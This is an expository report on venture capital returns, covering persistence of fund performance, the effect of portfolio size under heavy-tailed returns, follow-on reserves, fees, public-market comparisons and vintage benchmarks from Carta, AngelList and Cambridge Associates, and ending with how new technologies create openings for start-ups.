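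| Type of fund | Share reaching the top quarter, all years | Share reaching the top quarter, funds begun after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous fund in the top quarter on its final or latest results | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Previous fund in the top quarter when the firm was raising the new one | 33.5% | 30.4% |
| Firm's first fund | 27.1% | 29.5% |

The 45.1% figure is not much use to limited partners, because they must commit to a firm's next fund years before they know the previous fund's final results. After 2000, a firm whose previous fund ranked in the top quarter on the information available at the time had a 30.4% chance of another top-quarter fund. First-time funds did almost as well, at 29.5%. Harris and colleagues suggest that experienced investors who left established firms may be running some of these first-time funds.

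Another problem is that a firm usually starts a new fund while the old one still holds companies, so a boom can raise the returns of both. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, estimated that this overlap accounts for 44% of the apparent persistence across private equity as a whole, including buyout funds. Harris and colleagues reduced the problem by looking at the fund before last, and still found that good venture results tended to repeat.

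After allowing for the overlap between each firm's successive funds, Korteweg and Sørensen found that the top quarter of private equity firms could expect to earn 7 to 8 percentage points a year more than the bottom quarter. But luck affects venture funds so much that limited partners would need to see at least 25 past funds to identify a top-quarter venture firm with reasonable confidence. A firm that raised a fund every three years would take about 75 years to build that record. So venture firms probably do differ, but limited partners can't identify the better ones from their returns soon enough for it to help much.

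Some limited partners may have better information about funds than past returns provide. In *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity*, Cavagnaro, Sensoy and colleagues compared limited partners' actual results with what they would have earned from randomly assigned venture and buyout funds. The actual results varied more than the random ones, which suggests that some limited partners are consistently better than others at choosing funds. Access could also explain some of the difference, because successful venture firms often limit how much they raise and rely on existing investors.

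A fund's return reflects the firm's skill at picking companies, its access to deals and the help it gives companies after investing, so none of these fund studies can show why some venture firms do better.

### How early luck can turn into access

Nanda and colleagues tracked individual investments that American venture firms made between 1961 and 2008 to test whether investors can pick winners early. Each extra stock-market listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate about 8% higher among its later ones, or roughly 21.6% instead of 20%. The advantage had largely faded by a firm's 60th investment, which a typical firm would make in its third or fourth fund.

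About half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only investments from the same year, state, industry and stage. Successful firms benefited partly from staying in fields and regions that continued to do well.

The researchers then asked why the first ten investments had succeeded. If a firm chose or helped companies unusually well, its companies should have done better than similar companies that other investors had backed. But the success of those other companies predicted the firm's later results about as well as its own early record did. Much of the firm's early success seems to have come from investing in the right place at the right time.

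Nanda and colleagues tested whether spotting the right place and time is a skill too. When firms moved into fields and regions that were new to them, those with more early success were no better than the others at choosing promising ones.

However, early success changed how firms invested. They joined larger groups of investors, put more money into each company and made fewer of their investments in a company's first round. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained when similar investments were compared.

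Nanda and colleagues conclude that founders and other investors take a venture firm's early success as a sign of skill and therefore offer it better companies. When those companies do well, the firm's reputation grows, even if the early success was luck. They cite earlier work showing that founders will accept a lower valuation from a prestigious investor, so reputation may also get the firm a better price. They also quote Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz, who guessed that success is about 10% picking companies and 90% finding the right deals and getting founders to choose the firm.

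The case for access is still indirect, because the data don't record which companies a firm had the chance to fund. The study also counts listings and acquisitions, not returns, so it can't show whether firms that moved to later rounds made higher profits. It includes only a firm's first investment in each company, so it can't detect skill in deciding when to invest more.

Help from investors may still be useful. Nanda and colleagues cite research finding that companies went public more often when their investors could monitor and advise them more closely. If most venture firms give equally useful help, all their companies may benefit without any one firm outperforming the others.

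Some research has found that most of the lasting differences in venture investors' performance are between individual partners, not firms. Partners who leave to start a new fund can probably take their reputation and contacts with them, which may be one reason first-time funds do well.

Investors without a reputation can still see many companies if they look for them. The Chicago firm started with a fund of just $1 million, yet it considered about a third of the Midwestern start-ups that raised seed money. It found most of its candidates itself, through sources such as conferences and start-up programmes. Its record suggests that a newcomer can learn to avoid many weak companies but will still struggle to tell which of the others will become enormous. This is one argument for backing more of them.

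## How many companies to back, and when to invest more

An investor who backs more companies is more likely to own one of the rare enormous successes, but has less money for each. The investor faces a similar choice when a company in the portfolio does well and sells new shares, because money spent on those shares can't go into another start-up.

### What a small portfolio misses

Suppose one company in 200 returns 200 times the money, and every other company returns what the investor put in. The average return is then about 2x. The chance that a portfolio of n companies includes at least one big winner is 1 − 0.995^n.

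| Companies held | Chance of holding a big winner | Typical (median) result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1x | 2x |
| 50 | 22% | 1x | 2x |
| 100 | 39% | 1x | 2x |
| 200 | 63% | 2x | 2x |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2x | 2x |

Nine in ten of the 20-company funds have no big winner and only get their money back. The other tenth make about 11x or more, which raises the average to 2x. Adding companies doesn't change the average if each new one is as good a bet as the rest. It moves the typical result towards the average, but the investor gives up most of the chance of an 11x fund.

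Returns of 200x are probably rarer than this. Farina and colleagues fitted a curve to venture returns, and it implies that about one investment in 800 returns 200x or more. At that rate, a fund of 200 companies would have a 22% chance of holding at least one.

Carta's *Should VCs Be More Open to Spray and Pray Investing* describes the same trade-off. It gives a diversified fund a 77% chance of doubling its money, against 47% for a concentrated one. The chances of tripling it are much closer, at 27% and 22%. At the top 5% of outcomes, the concentrated fund does better, returning 4.8x against 4.0x. Carta's advice is only that a seed fund that backs 15 companies would probably do better with 20.

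Othman ran a similar comparison on real investments, drawing 50,000 random portfolios of ten companies from the 1,808 AngelList deals. An equal stake in all 1,808 did better than 66% of these portfolios before fees and 74% after fees. The best random portfolio usually made around 19x. Random portfolios of 100 or more companies consistently did worse than the whole market after fees, because management fees cost them more than they could gain from a lucky selection.

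Othman uses this result to argue against Thiel's advice to hold seven or eight companies. But the imaginary managers picked at random, while Thiel's advice assumes good judgement. In the 1-in-200 example, a seven-company fund would need judgement good enough to pick companies that each had a 13% chance of becoming a big winner, about 27 times the chance of a random pick, to match the 200-company fund's 63% chance of holding one. In Jang and Kaplan's study, the companies that the Chicago firm funded were only four or five times as likely to raise over $10 million as those it barely looked at.

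A limited partner can also spread its money across funds. A pension fund that invests in 30 funds, each with 20 companies and no overlap, has stakes in 600 companies, which gives it a 95% chance of owning a big winner. A small portfolio is therefore riskiest for the fund's manager and for individuals who put their savings into a handful of start-ups.

### The argument for backing every credible company

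Othman (2019), in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, made the bolder claim that backing more seed companies raises the expected return itself. Othman, then head of data science at AngelList, based the argument on a theoretical model fitted to thousands of deals on its platform.

In the model, a company grows fastest in the first year after the seed round, and then its growth slows. In Kauffman Fellows' interview *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman said that a company can be expected to grow about as much in its first year as in years three and four combined, or in years four through six combined.

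Suppose a successful company triples in value in its first year and again over years four to six. Suppose also that it triples over years three and four, and that its growth keeps slowing. Its value must then at least triple over years two and three. By the end of year six, a seed investor therefore makes at least 27 times their money, before dilution, while someone who buys at the end of year three makes three times theirs.

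Seed investors hold companies through their fastest-growing years and have longer to compound, and both make the largest returns more extreme. In Othman's model, the tail exponent of seed returns falls below 1 once companies have been growing for a little over five years. The expected return is then infinite, and the average return of a portfolio typically rises with the number of companies in it, roughly as n^(1/a − 1), where n is the number of companies and a is the tail exponent. If a is 0.8, investing in ten times as many companies raises the typical average return by a factor of about 1.8.

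This is also why missing the best deal can cost more than making all the bad ones. A $10,000 investment can lose at most $10,000, but an investor who turns down the chance to put that amount into a company that returns 5,000x, roughly what Uber's earliest investors made, misses a profit of almost $50 million. That would cover the losses on 4,999 investments of the same size that failed completely.

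In Othman's Series D example, a winner returns 5x. Missing it means losing out on a profit of four times the stake, which is less than the loss from five failures, so being selective makes sense again. For the rounds in between, Reynolds, in *AngelList Research*, quotes the report's view that holding more companies can still improve the typical result at Series A and perhaps Series B, but that the cost of missing a winner is limited.

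Othman concluded that any selective seed investor without perfect foresight will eventually do worse than someone who backs every credible company. That could take a very long time, so Othman also simulated ten-year periods. In those simulations, fewer than 10% of the selective investors beat the broad portfolio, even when they had some skill.

### Where the argument weakens

The claim about expected returns holds only if the tail exponent is below 1, and the evidence for that is mixed. SyndicateRoom's *The science of startup investing* found an exponent equivalent to 0.8 in British data, but SyndicateRoom is an investment firm with an interest in the answer. Othman's own direct fit to AngelList's profitable investments gave about 1.3. At 1.3, the average return is finite, extra random picks don't raise it, and an investor with enough skill can stay ahead of the broad portfolio indefinitely.

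Othman pointed out that an unlimited average also has the absurd implication that any early-stage investment is worth making at any price. No company can grow without limit, so the argument must fail at some price. Most small portfolios still miss the biggest winners under either exponent.

The harder practical problem is deciding which companies are "credible". In the 2019 study, the word effectively meant companies like the past winners on AngelList, which doesn't help someone deciding today. Othman suggested asking whether some attainable version of the company could raise a Series A. But a seed company may be two people with a slide deck and six months of part-time work, and judging what it could become is the skill that a broad portfolio was supposed to make unnecessary.

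Othman later put a clearer limit on the 2019 advice to index as broadly as possible. In December 2025, Othman wrote that as the quality of start-ups declines, their prices fall, but their prospects of a large exit fall faster. Below a certain quality, the winners no longer come from a distribution with an unlimited average, and Othman calls broad investing there "no longer defensible". In September 2026, AngelList published another article by Othman, titled *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed*.

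### Ten thousand AngelList investors

AngelList also studied its customers' returns. In *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, Koh and Othman (2020) examined 10,665 people and institutions that had invested through the platform, counting every company they held directly or through small funds. They grouped the investors by number of companies, from one to 100, and fitted a straight line to the groups' results. Each additional company was associated with a median annual return 0.090 percentage points higher and a mean annual return 0.069 percentage points higher.

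By the first figure, an investor with 100 companies would earn almost 9 percentage points a year more than an investor with one. But most of the difference appears well before 100 companies.

| Dividing line | Median annual return at or below the line | Median annual return above the line | Share of investors at or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 companies | 0.0% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 69% |
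| 25 | 2.0% | 11.1% | 81% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 11.9% | 87% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 11.5% | 93% |

Almost 90% of investors who backed 90 or more companies were ahead, at least on paper, compared with fewer than half of those who backed three or fewer.

The rise in median returns is expected, because larger portfolios are less likely to miss the rare big winners. Koh and Othman think the rise in mean returns is more informative, since adding companies shouldn't raise the mean unless the tail is extremely heavy. That would be true of return multiples, but they averaged annual returns, and that average can rise with portfolio size even without such a heavy tail.

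If one company returns nothing after five years and another returns four times the money, two investors who each back a different one have an average multiple of 2x. Their annual returns are −100% and 32%, which average −34%. Someone who splits the same money evenly between both companies also gets 2x, which is 15% a year. Diversification raises the average annual return here without increasing profit, so the AngelList result doesn't require an unlimited average.

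Koh and Othman's study also doesn't show that people would earn more by adding companies. Koh and Othman acknowledge that investors with better judgement may also have more money to spread around. Some institutions on AngelList also had better access to deals. Poor returns could also keep portfolios small, because people whose first few investments fail may give up. Portfolio size explained only 23% of the variation in the groups' median returns, and individual results would vary much more.

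AngelList also had a product to sell, its Access Fund, which usually had a $125,000 minimum. The study found that investors in the fund did better than other customers who had started in the same year. It described the fund as a broad index, but a three-person committee chose the investments, so the fund's success could reflect good selection as much as breadth.

### The costs of spreading money widely

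A broad portfolio pays off only if it includes the winners. jordsnel argues in *Indexing Venture and Other Fools' Errands* that indexing venture capital without access to the top 1% will produce mediocre returns. In the 1-in-200 example, an outsider who can get into only half of the winners' rounds has a one-in-400 chance of backing a winner with each investment. The average return falls from 2x to 1.5x, however many companies the outsider backs.

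A fund that splits $8 million evenly among 200 companies invests $40,000 in each, which buys only 0.4% of a company valued at $10 million. A stake that small can earn the same multiple as a large one, but it gives the fund little claim on the founders' time and may not come with the right to buy more shares later.

The fund also has less time to help each company. Reynolds recalls that Bryce Roberts, then at O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures, compared spray-and-pray investing to roulette and said the real work was finding good companies and helping to build them. If close attention doubled a company's chance of a 200x return to one in 100, the average return would rise from 2x to 3x, which diversification alone could not achieve. Even then, 82% of funds with 20 companies would have no 200x return.

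In 2013, the venture investor Brad Feld and his partners started one of AngelList's first syndicates, which are groups that invest together in individual companies. They stopped making new investments through it after two years because keeping up the fast pace of investing took too much effort.

### Saving money for later rounds

Many venture funds hold back part of their money, called reserves, for follow-on investments in companies they have already backed. They often have a pro rata right, which lets them buy enough new shares to keep their percentage of the company. Hunter Walk recalls that when he and his partner started the seed firm Homebrew in 2012 and 2013, the usual advice was to reserve 20% to 50% of a fund. He now thinks early-stage funds of $100 million or less should reserve almost nothing (Walk 2026, *I've Changed My Mind*).

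Reserving money for follow-on investments reduces the number of companies a fund can back. A fund with $8 million and cheques of $100,000 can back 80 companies, which gives it a 33% chance of holding at least one 1-in-200 winner. If it reserves half its money, it can back only 40, and the chance falls to 18%. The follow-on investments have to earn enough to make up for that lower chance.

*Should Seed Investors Follow On?* (Othman, 2019) uses 10,000 simulations to compare three strategies: never follow on, always follow on at Series A, or follow on only if the first investment has at least doubled. Under the third strategy, the investor buys more shares only after their price has risen, which makes them a worse purchase than the first shares unless the company's prospects have improved by more than the price.

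Suppose a new seed investment at a $10 million valuation has a 2% chance of a $2 billion exit, and dilution halves the stake before then. Success returns 100x, so the average return is 2x. A company the fund has already backed is raising a Series A at a $40 million valuation, and later dilution will cut the new stake to 60% of its original size. Success there would return 30x, so the company needs a 6.7% chance of the same exit to match the seed investment's average return. If the Series A valuation is $100 million, it needs a 17% chance.

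The profit on the original shares doesn't affect this comparison, because the fund keeps those shares either way. Walk likewise advises managers to judge each follow-on against a new investment. He would buy if the manager agrees with the market's price and still expects a return of 50x or 100x from there. If the price looks crazy, he would hold, or even sell some shares over time. He is most interested in companies that the manager believes in much more than the market does, and would consider investing more in them before their next round, while the price is still low.

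An existing investor should have an advantage here because it has watched the company for a year or two. Walk thinks this advantage has shrunk because the next round now often comes within weeks or months of the first. Large firms that accept lower returns have also turned pricing into something like an auction. When a company is doing very well, its founders and new investors may press the early fund to buy less than its full share. The fund may therefore find it easiest to make follow-on investments in its weaker companies.

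Thiel said in 2012 that Founders Fund had done very well by investing enough to keep its ownership percentage when smart investors led rounds at higher valuations. But Walk says so many new firms now lead rounds that he often regards their involvement as a neutral or even negative sign.

In *VC Reserves for Follow-On Can Hurt More Than Help*, Walker (2026) looked at 547 companies that raised a Series B in 2018. Of these, 39% were never worth more than they were then, and 66% were never worth more than twice as much. Walker would reserve only about 10% of a seed fund for follow-on investments, though many funds hold back 40% to 50%.

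Buying at Series B may still have been worthwhile despite these figures, because a few large gains can outweigh many disappointments in later rounds too. If the 34% of companies that more than doubled returned 6x on average and the rest returned 0.5x, the group would average almost 2.4x. The figures show that a fund shouldn't follow on automatically, but not whether following on earns more than putting the same money into new seed companies.

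### The pull of companies already in the portfolio

Investors may also put more money into a company simply because they have already invested in it, a tendency called escalation of commitment. *E365* (Weisburd, 2026), a podcast interview with the Stanford finance professor Ilya Strebulaev, discusses why follow-on decisions matter more than first investments, and the bias that leads venture investors to put more money into bad ones. *When to Sell, Next Wave in AI, the Follow-On Trap* (Retterath, 2026) also highlights Stanford research on how insiders bias follow-on decisions.

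Suppose a fund has put $1 million into a company that will close unless it gets another $500,000, which no one else will provide. The rescue has a 10% chance of working. If it works, the new shares will be worth $3 million and the old ones $1 million, so the fund would be paying $500,000 for an average return of $400,000. It should refuse, but paying would let the manager put off admitting that the first million is gone.

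If the same rescue had a 15% chance of success, it would be worth $600,000 on average, and the fund should pay for it. Follow-on money can keep a sound company alive when funding is scarce. Existing investors may be the only people who know enough to provide it, but they also have the most reason to overestimate the company's chances.

Having a new investor set the price partly protects against this bias, but existing investors have increasingly led the largest late rounds. ION Analytics reports that these investors are trying to preserve their stakes and board control in their strongest companies, now that large late-stage stakes are harder to buy. In 2026 Coatue, an existing investor, led a round that valued the data company Databricks at $188 billion, 40% more than in February.

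New shares aren't a good purchase just because they let an investor keep its percentage of a company. For a buyer in that round to make ten times its money, Databricks would have to be worth almost $1.9 trillion, even with no further dilution. A very large fund may be happy to double its money, but a small seed fund would need a good reason to buy those shares instead of backing another 20 start-ups.

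## What venture funds have earned for their investors

A fund can choose its companies well and still earn its limited partners less than public stocks would have. Fees and the manager's share of the profit reduce their return, and their money is tied up for a decade or more. Much of the gain that recent funds report is still an estimate.

### From the companies' return to the investors'

Venture funds still usually charge "two and twenty." Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* found a median yearly fee of 2% while funds are making new investments, and a median profit share of 20%. On the terms of the earlier example, a $100 million fund pays $20 million in fees over ten years, leaving $80 million to invest, and the manager keeps a fifth of any proceeds above $100 million.

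| Average return on the companies | Proceeds | Manager's profit share | Limited partners receive | Net multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | $80m | $0 | $80m | 0.80x |
| 1.5x | $120m | $4m | $116m | 1.16x |
| 2x | $160m | $12m | $148m | 1.48x |
| 3x | $240m | $28m | $212m | 2.12x |
| 4.4x | $350m | $50m | $300m | 3.00x |

The companies have to return 1.25x before the limited partners get their money back. If the companies return 2.06x, Levine's estimate for an average portfolio, the limited partners get about 1.5x, or roughly 6% a year.

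According to Axios' *Pro Rata*, a quarter of funds charge an annual fee of 2.5% or more. If the companies return 3x, limited partners get 2.0x after ten years of a 2.5% fee, compared with 2.12x at 2%. They get 2.24x if the manager charges 2% for five years and 1% for the next five.

Small funds spend a larger share of their money on operating expenses. Carta found that the median fund of $1 million to $10 million spends 3.4% of its size on them in its first five years, compared with 1% for funds above $100 million.

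Some small funds seem to lose much less to fees than this example does. AngelList's *The Fund Benchmarks Report 2025* (2026) covers more than 1,000 funds, mostly small seed funds. The median 2017 fund had put 97% of its committed money into start-ups, although a little of that may be early proceeds that the manager reinvested.

### What the same money would have earned in shares

A net multiple doesn't tell investors whether they would have done better elsewhere. The public market equivalent, or PME, compares a fund with listed shares by imagining that the same sums went into and out of a stock index on the same dates. In its most common form, every payment grows at the index's rate until the end date, and then

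PME = (grown value of money received + value of remaining holdings) / (grown value of money paid in)

A result above 1 means that the fund beat the index.

Suppose limited partners pay a fund $50 million at the start and $50 million two years later. They receive $80 million after six years and $170 million after ten, which is 2.5 times their money. Invested in shares returning 10% a year, the payments in would have grown to $237 million by year ten and the payments out to $287 million. The PME is the second figure divided by the first, or 1.21, so the fund did better than shares. If shares return 15% a year, the figures are $355 million and $310 million, and the PME is 0.87, so the fund did worse.

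Venture funds' returns relative to listed shares have varied greatly by decade. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, in *Private Equity Performance* (2014), found that American venture funds beat listed shares on average in the 1990s and trailed them in the 2000s. AngelList, citing the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, notes that 2000 was the last vintage in which the typical venture fund lost money.

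Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) extends the comparison to 31 March 2026. It pools the returns, after all fees, of 2,836 American venture funds formed since 1981. Its version of the PME is the return an investor would have earned by buying index shares whenever the funds called for money and, whenever they paid out, selling the same proportion of the shares as the funds paid out of their value. The figures below are yearly returns.

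| Period | Venture funds | World shares | Small American companies (Russell 2000) | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26.1% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 3 years | 11.0% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 21.5% |
| 5 years | 7.4% | 10.6% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| 10 years | 16.0% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 17.2% |
| 15 years | 15.6% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 15.8% |
| 20 years | 13.0% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 13.0% |
| 25 years | 9.0% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 12.1% |

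Over 10, 15 and 20 years, venture funds beat global and small-company shares by about four to six percentage points a year. They did no better than the Nasdaq, which is probably the fairest comparison because it is full of technology companies. Anyone could have bought a Nasdaq index fund cheaply and sold it on any trading day.

The 25-year period begins in March 2001, so it includes the weak years after the dot-com boom but not the boom itself. The gap of more than ten percentage points between the three-year returns of venture and the Nasdaq is partly due to timing. When the three-year period began in March 2023, listed shares had already fallen, while many funds probably still valued their companies at older, higher prices.

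These are pooled results, so large funds count for more than small ones. They also cover a better group of funds than many people can invest in. Cambridge Associates includes only funds it considers "institutional quality" and sometimes removes funds that stop reporting.

### The average fund and the typical fund

A few venture funds do so well that most funds fall below the average, so an investor who owns only one will probably earn less than the average. AngelList's after-fee figures for 1 January 2026 show how widely returns vary among funds of the same vintage.

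| Vintage | Median TVPI | Top-quarter threshold | Top-tenth threshold | Median DPI | Top-tenth DPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.30x | 6.37x | 11.03x | 0.31x | 1.33x |
| 2018 | 2.76x | 3.79x | 8.25x | 0.38x | 1.81x |
| 2019 | 2.48x | 4.02x | 8.02x | 0.09x | 0.83x |
| 2020 | 1.59x | 2.47x | 3.53x | 0.06x | 1.29x |
| 2021 | 1.09x | 1.31x | 1.69x | 0.01x | 0.13x |
| 2022 | 1.07x | 1.34x | 1.61x | 0.00x | 0.21x |
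| 2023 | 1.06x | 1.34x | 1.61x | 0.00x | 0.09x |
| 2024 | 1.02x | 1.10x | 1.29x | 0.00x | 0.00x |

An investor who had put $1 into every fund on the platform would have had a TVPI of 2.08x and a DPI of 0.19x, with more than 90% of the value still on paper.

A fund's starting year matters so much because prices rose everywhere at once. During 2021 the median 2017 fund's TVPI rose from 1.63x to 3.66x, while its DPI rose only from 0.04x to 0.07x. Funds from 2018, 2019 and 2020 also gained value that year, although they held different companies. Funds that began in 2021 or later missed most of the rise. A manager who started in 2017 can therefore look far more skilful than one who started in 2021, and comparisons between funds mean little unless they started in the same year.

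Carta's figures are much lower than AngelList's. At the end of 2025, the median TVPI of 2019 funds on Carta was 1.33x and the threshold for the top tenth was 3.01x, compared with 2.48x and 8.02x on AngelList. The gap between the medians was about as wide for 2017 funds.

The Carta and AngelList figures are much closer for cash paid out. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* for the first quarter of 2026 found that fewer than 20% of 2017 and 2018 funds had paid out as much as their limited partners had put in. On AngelList, the share was between 10% and 20%. The typical AngelList fund's lead over the typical Carta fund is therefore mostly in estimated value so far. AngelList advises limited partners to find out how their managers value companies.

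Annual returns also show that few funds do well. Carta found that the threshold for the top tenth of funds was above 20% a year for every vintage from 2017 to 2024 except 2021, but the threshold for the top quarter was never above 15.5%. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* reports single-digit median returns for North American funds of vintages since 2019, based on data from PitchBook and the industry's trade association.

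### Four cents on the dollar

*The transformation of venture capital for incumbents, entrants, and aspirants* (Chu, 2026) reports that the typical American fund launched in 2019 has returned only four cents per dollar invested. Carta's report for early 2026 similarly describes the median DPI (cash distributed per dollar paid in) of 2019 and 2020 funds as "barely over zero". AngelList's figure for 2019 funds was nine cents in January 2026, and *Fund Benchmarks* (Othman, 2026) put it at 15 cents in July. The figure depends on the sample, but the typical fund had paid back very little after about seven years.

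Carta's reports are not quite consistent on how many 2019 funds have returned any money to investors. Its early-2026 report put the share at less than half, in which case the median payout would be zero, but its *VC Fund Performance* for the second quarter of 2025 had already put it at 53%. A fund can't undo a payment, so the group of funds most likely changed between reports.

Chu also cites Carta data showing that the TVPI threshold for the top tenth of funds rose by about 25% in two years while the median barely moved. Carta's earlier reports support the claim about the top tenth better than the claim about the median. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance* put the top-tenth threshold for 2017 funds at 3.52x and the median at 1.76x. One quarter later, the threshold had risen 16% to 4.08x and the median 7% to 1.89x, though a change in the sample could also account for some of that. By early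 2026, Carta said that medians had risen steadily for six quarters in every vintage from 2017 to 2024. The best funds are gaining faster, probably helped by their AI holdings, but the typical fund has gained as well.

Funds need exits to turn these gains into cash. *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports from PitchBook data that exits were still few in November 2026. Private companies worth more than $1 billion had a combined value of $5.3 trillion at their latest funding prices, according to *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元、超过45年科技IPO首日估值总和* (鲍), a Chinese news report that also draws on PitchBook.

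### Old prices for weak companies

The same report cites Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida who studies stock-market listings, who argues that venture funds have a lot of freedom in how they value their holdings. They can leave a struggling company at its old price while raising a successful one to the market's latest price, which makes the fund look better than it is.

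This can happen without dishonesty. If a company has had no new funding round, AngelList generally keeps the old value or marks it down at its discretion. Successful companies raise money often, so their values stay current. Struggling companies avoid raising money at a lower price for as long as they can.

Suppose a fund put $1 million into each of ten companies in 2021. Two have since raised money at four times the price, so the fund's stakes in them are valued at $8 million. The other eight have raised nothing since and are still valued at $8 million in total, which gives the fund 1.6 times its money on paper. But those eight stakes would be worth about $3.3 million at the 59.1% median resale discount Dina reported for companies that last raised money in 2021, and the fund would have about 1.1 times its money.

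Outsiders rarely check the valuations at the smallest funds. AngelList found that the vast majority of funds under $20 million have no audit, while all funds above $50 million do.

Old prices can also be too low. Google raised no private round between 1999 and its listing in 2004, so a fund that followed this rule would have kept it at its 1999 price until it listed, when it was worth far more. Ritter's criticism applies most strongly to funds that bought heavily near the 2021 peak and hold many companies that have raised no money since.

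A fund also can't keep its annual return up for long by leaving the reported value of its investments unchanged. A fund that has doubled its investors' money after five years has earned about 15% a year. If it still reports the same value after eight years, it has earned about 9% a year. Sourcery, a venture newsletter, quotes Carta figures in which the median annual return of 2017 funds fell from 16.8% at the end of 2021 to 12.0% three years later.

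### Fund size and stage

Small funds produce more of the very high returns. According to Carta data reported by Sourcery, a 2018 fund of $1 million to $10 million needed a TVPI of 4.03x at the end of 2024 to rank in the top tenth of funds its size, while a fund of $100 million or more needed 1.67x. Because the funds began in the same year, the 2021 boom can't explain the gap.

But the gap at the top could exist even if small funds' average return were no higher. The median AngelList fund holds only 16 companies, and results vary more among small portfolios, so small funds would still make up much of both the top and the bottom tenth of funds.

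Very large funds rarely multiply their money many times because even a very successful investment can be small relative to the fund. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* points out that a 50-fold return on a $10 million investment brings in $500 million. That is ten times the size of a $50 million fund, but only about 3% of the $15 billion in funds that Andreessen Horowitz closed in 2026. To triple $15 billion before fees, a firm that owns a tenth of each of its companies at exit needs those companies to be worth $450 billion in total.

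There is less evidence on early-stage and late-stage funds. Cambridge Associates' *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary* (2026) reports that venture funds returned 21.1% in 2025, while growth equity funds, which invest in more established companies, returned 11.9%. These figures cover a single year and combine funds of every age.

AngelList's *Data Center* reports that the platform's funds, most of which invest at the seed stage, have matched or beaten Cambridge Associates' venture benchmarks on annual return and DPI. Their lead was largest on TVPI in the older vintages. But AngelList sells services to these funds, and of the three measures, TVPI depends most on valuations. The comparison can't establish that early-stage funds earn more until more of the seed funds' holdings have turned into cash.

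### Twenty firms out of 3,000

In September 2026, Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners said on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast that only 20 of 3,000 American venture firms had repeatedly tripled their investors' money. The Chinese journalist 董 reports in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”* that Verdiyan meant firms with three or four funds that reached a net TVPI of 3x within the past 20 years.

TVPI includes the paper value of unsold holdings, so a firm could meet that definition without having paid its investors three times what they put in. A firm that has raised only one or two funds can't meet it, however well those funds did, so 20 out of 3,000 understates how often established firms succeed.

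Luck alone could also produce a list of about this length. Among funds on Carta in late 2025, a little over one in ten of those from 2017 and 2018 had reached 3x. If every fund had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, about 16 of every 1,000 firms with six funds would reach 3x at least three times, even if none had special skill. The short list is good reason to think repeated success is rare, but it doesn't show that the 20 firms will keep succeeding.

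Verdiyan isn't neutral. He used to work at Andreessen Horowitz, and Accolade has long invested in its funds. The conversation's broader argument was that medium-sized venture firms are dying out, which suits a very large firm like Andreessen Horowitz. It also included the claim that average venture returns over the past decade fell short of public markets in Cambridge Associates' data. Cambridge's pooled figures show that venture trailed the Nasdaq, but not world shares or shares in small American companies.

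### With access only to an average fund

In *The Median VC Fund Should Not Be Expected to Beat the S&P*, Walker (2025) thinks it is odd to compare the median fund with the stock market, because no manager raises money by promising median returns. Investors buy venture funds hoping to own one of the best.

That is reasonable for a limited partner who can get into the best funds, but past returns only weakly indicate which funds will do well. An investor without special access or judgement should expect a roughly typical result from a single fund. The typical 2017 fund stood at 1.89x after about eight years, according to Carta, with most of that value still unrealised. Later vintages stood much lower.

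Spreading money across many funds started in several different years would bring the result closer to the pooled average, which has been considerably better. Few people can do this directly, because funds set minimum investments and the best ones turn investors away. A fund that buys stakes in other funds can do it for them, but it adds a second layer of fees.

If listed shares return 10% a year and a venture fund has its investors' money for seven years on average, the fund must return 1.95x after fees to match them. On the terms in the first example, its companies must return about 2.7x, well above Levine's estimate for an average portfolio. Investing early closes that gap only if the fund also pays low enough prices or finds more than its share of the winners.

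## Why new technologies create openings for start-ups

New technology may help an early-stage fund find successful start-ups and buy stakes in them cheaply. It can open markets that no established company serves yet, where a small company has room to grow. Nobody knows how big those markets will be, so some investors stay away, which may keep the price of a stake down.

### Markets that established companies leave alone

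Large companies often have good reasons to ignore a new market. Suppose a new product could bring in $20 million in its first year. That would be a great result for a start-up, but it would add only 0.2% to the revenue of a company that sells $10 billion a year.

A new technology can also force an established company to replace equipment that still works. The economist Carlota Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, gives the example of factories where belts carried power from a steam engine to the machines. Electricity let each machine plug straight into the supply. A new factory could start that way, while an old one had to remove its belts first. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) also says that managers who succeeded with the old technology have to unlearn much of what they know about competing.

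The opening doesn't last, because once a start-up has shown that customers want the product, a larger company can copy it and sell it to its existing customers. Other start-ups also enter the market, as the disk-drive makers of the early 1980s found. Being first to market helps a start-up's investors only if the company builds a lead that rivals can't easily close.

### Unknown odds and low prices

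In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't.

Insurers mostly deal with measurable risks. They know roughly how many houses will burn down, though not which ones, so they can treat the losses as an ordinary cost. Competition then pushes premiums down towards that cost. Knight thought profit could persist only where nobody can measure the odds and people have to rely on judgement. Investors in a new technology are in that position because they have few past cases from which to estimate the odds.

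Many people dislike unknown odds. They would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. If investors feel the same way about start-ups, fewer of them will compete to fund companies with untested technology.

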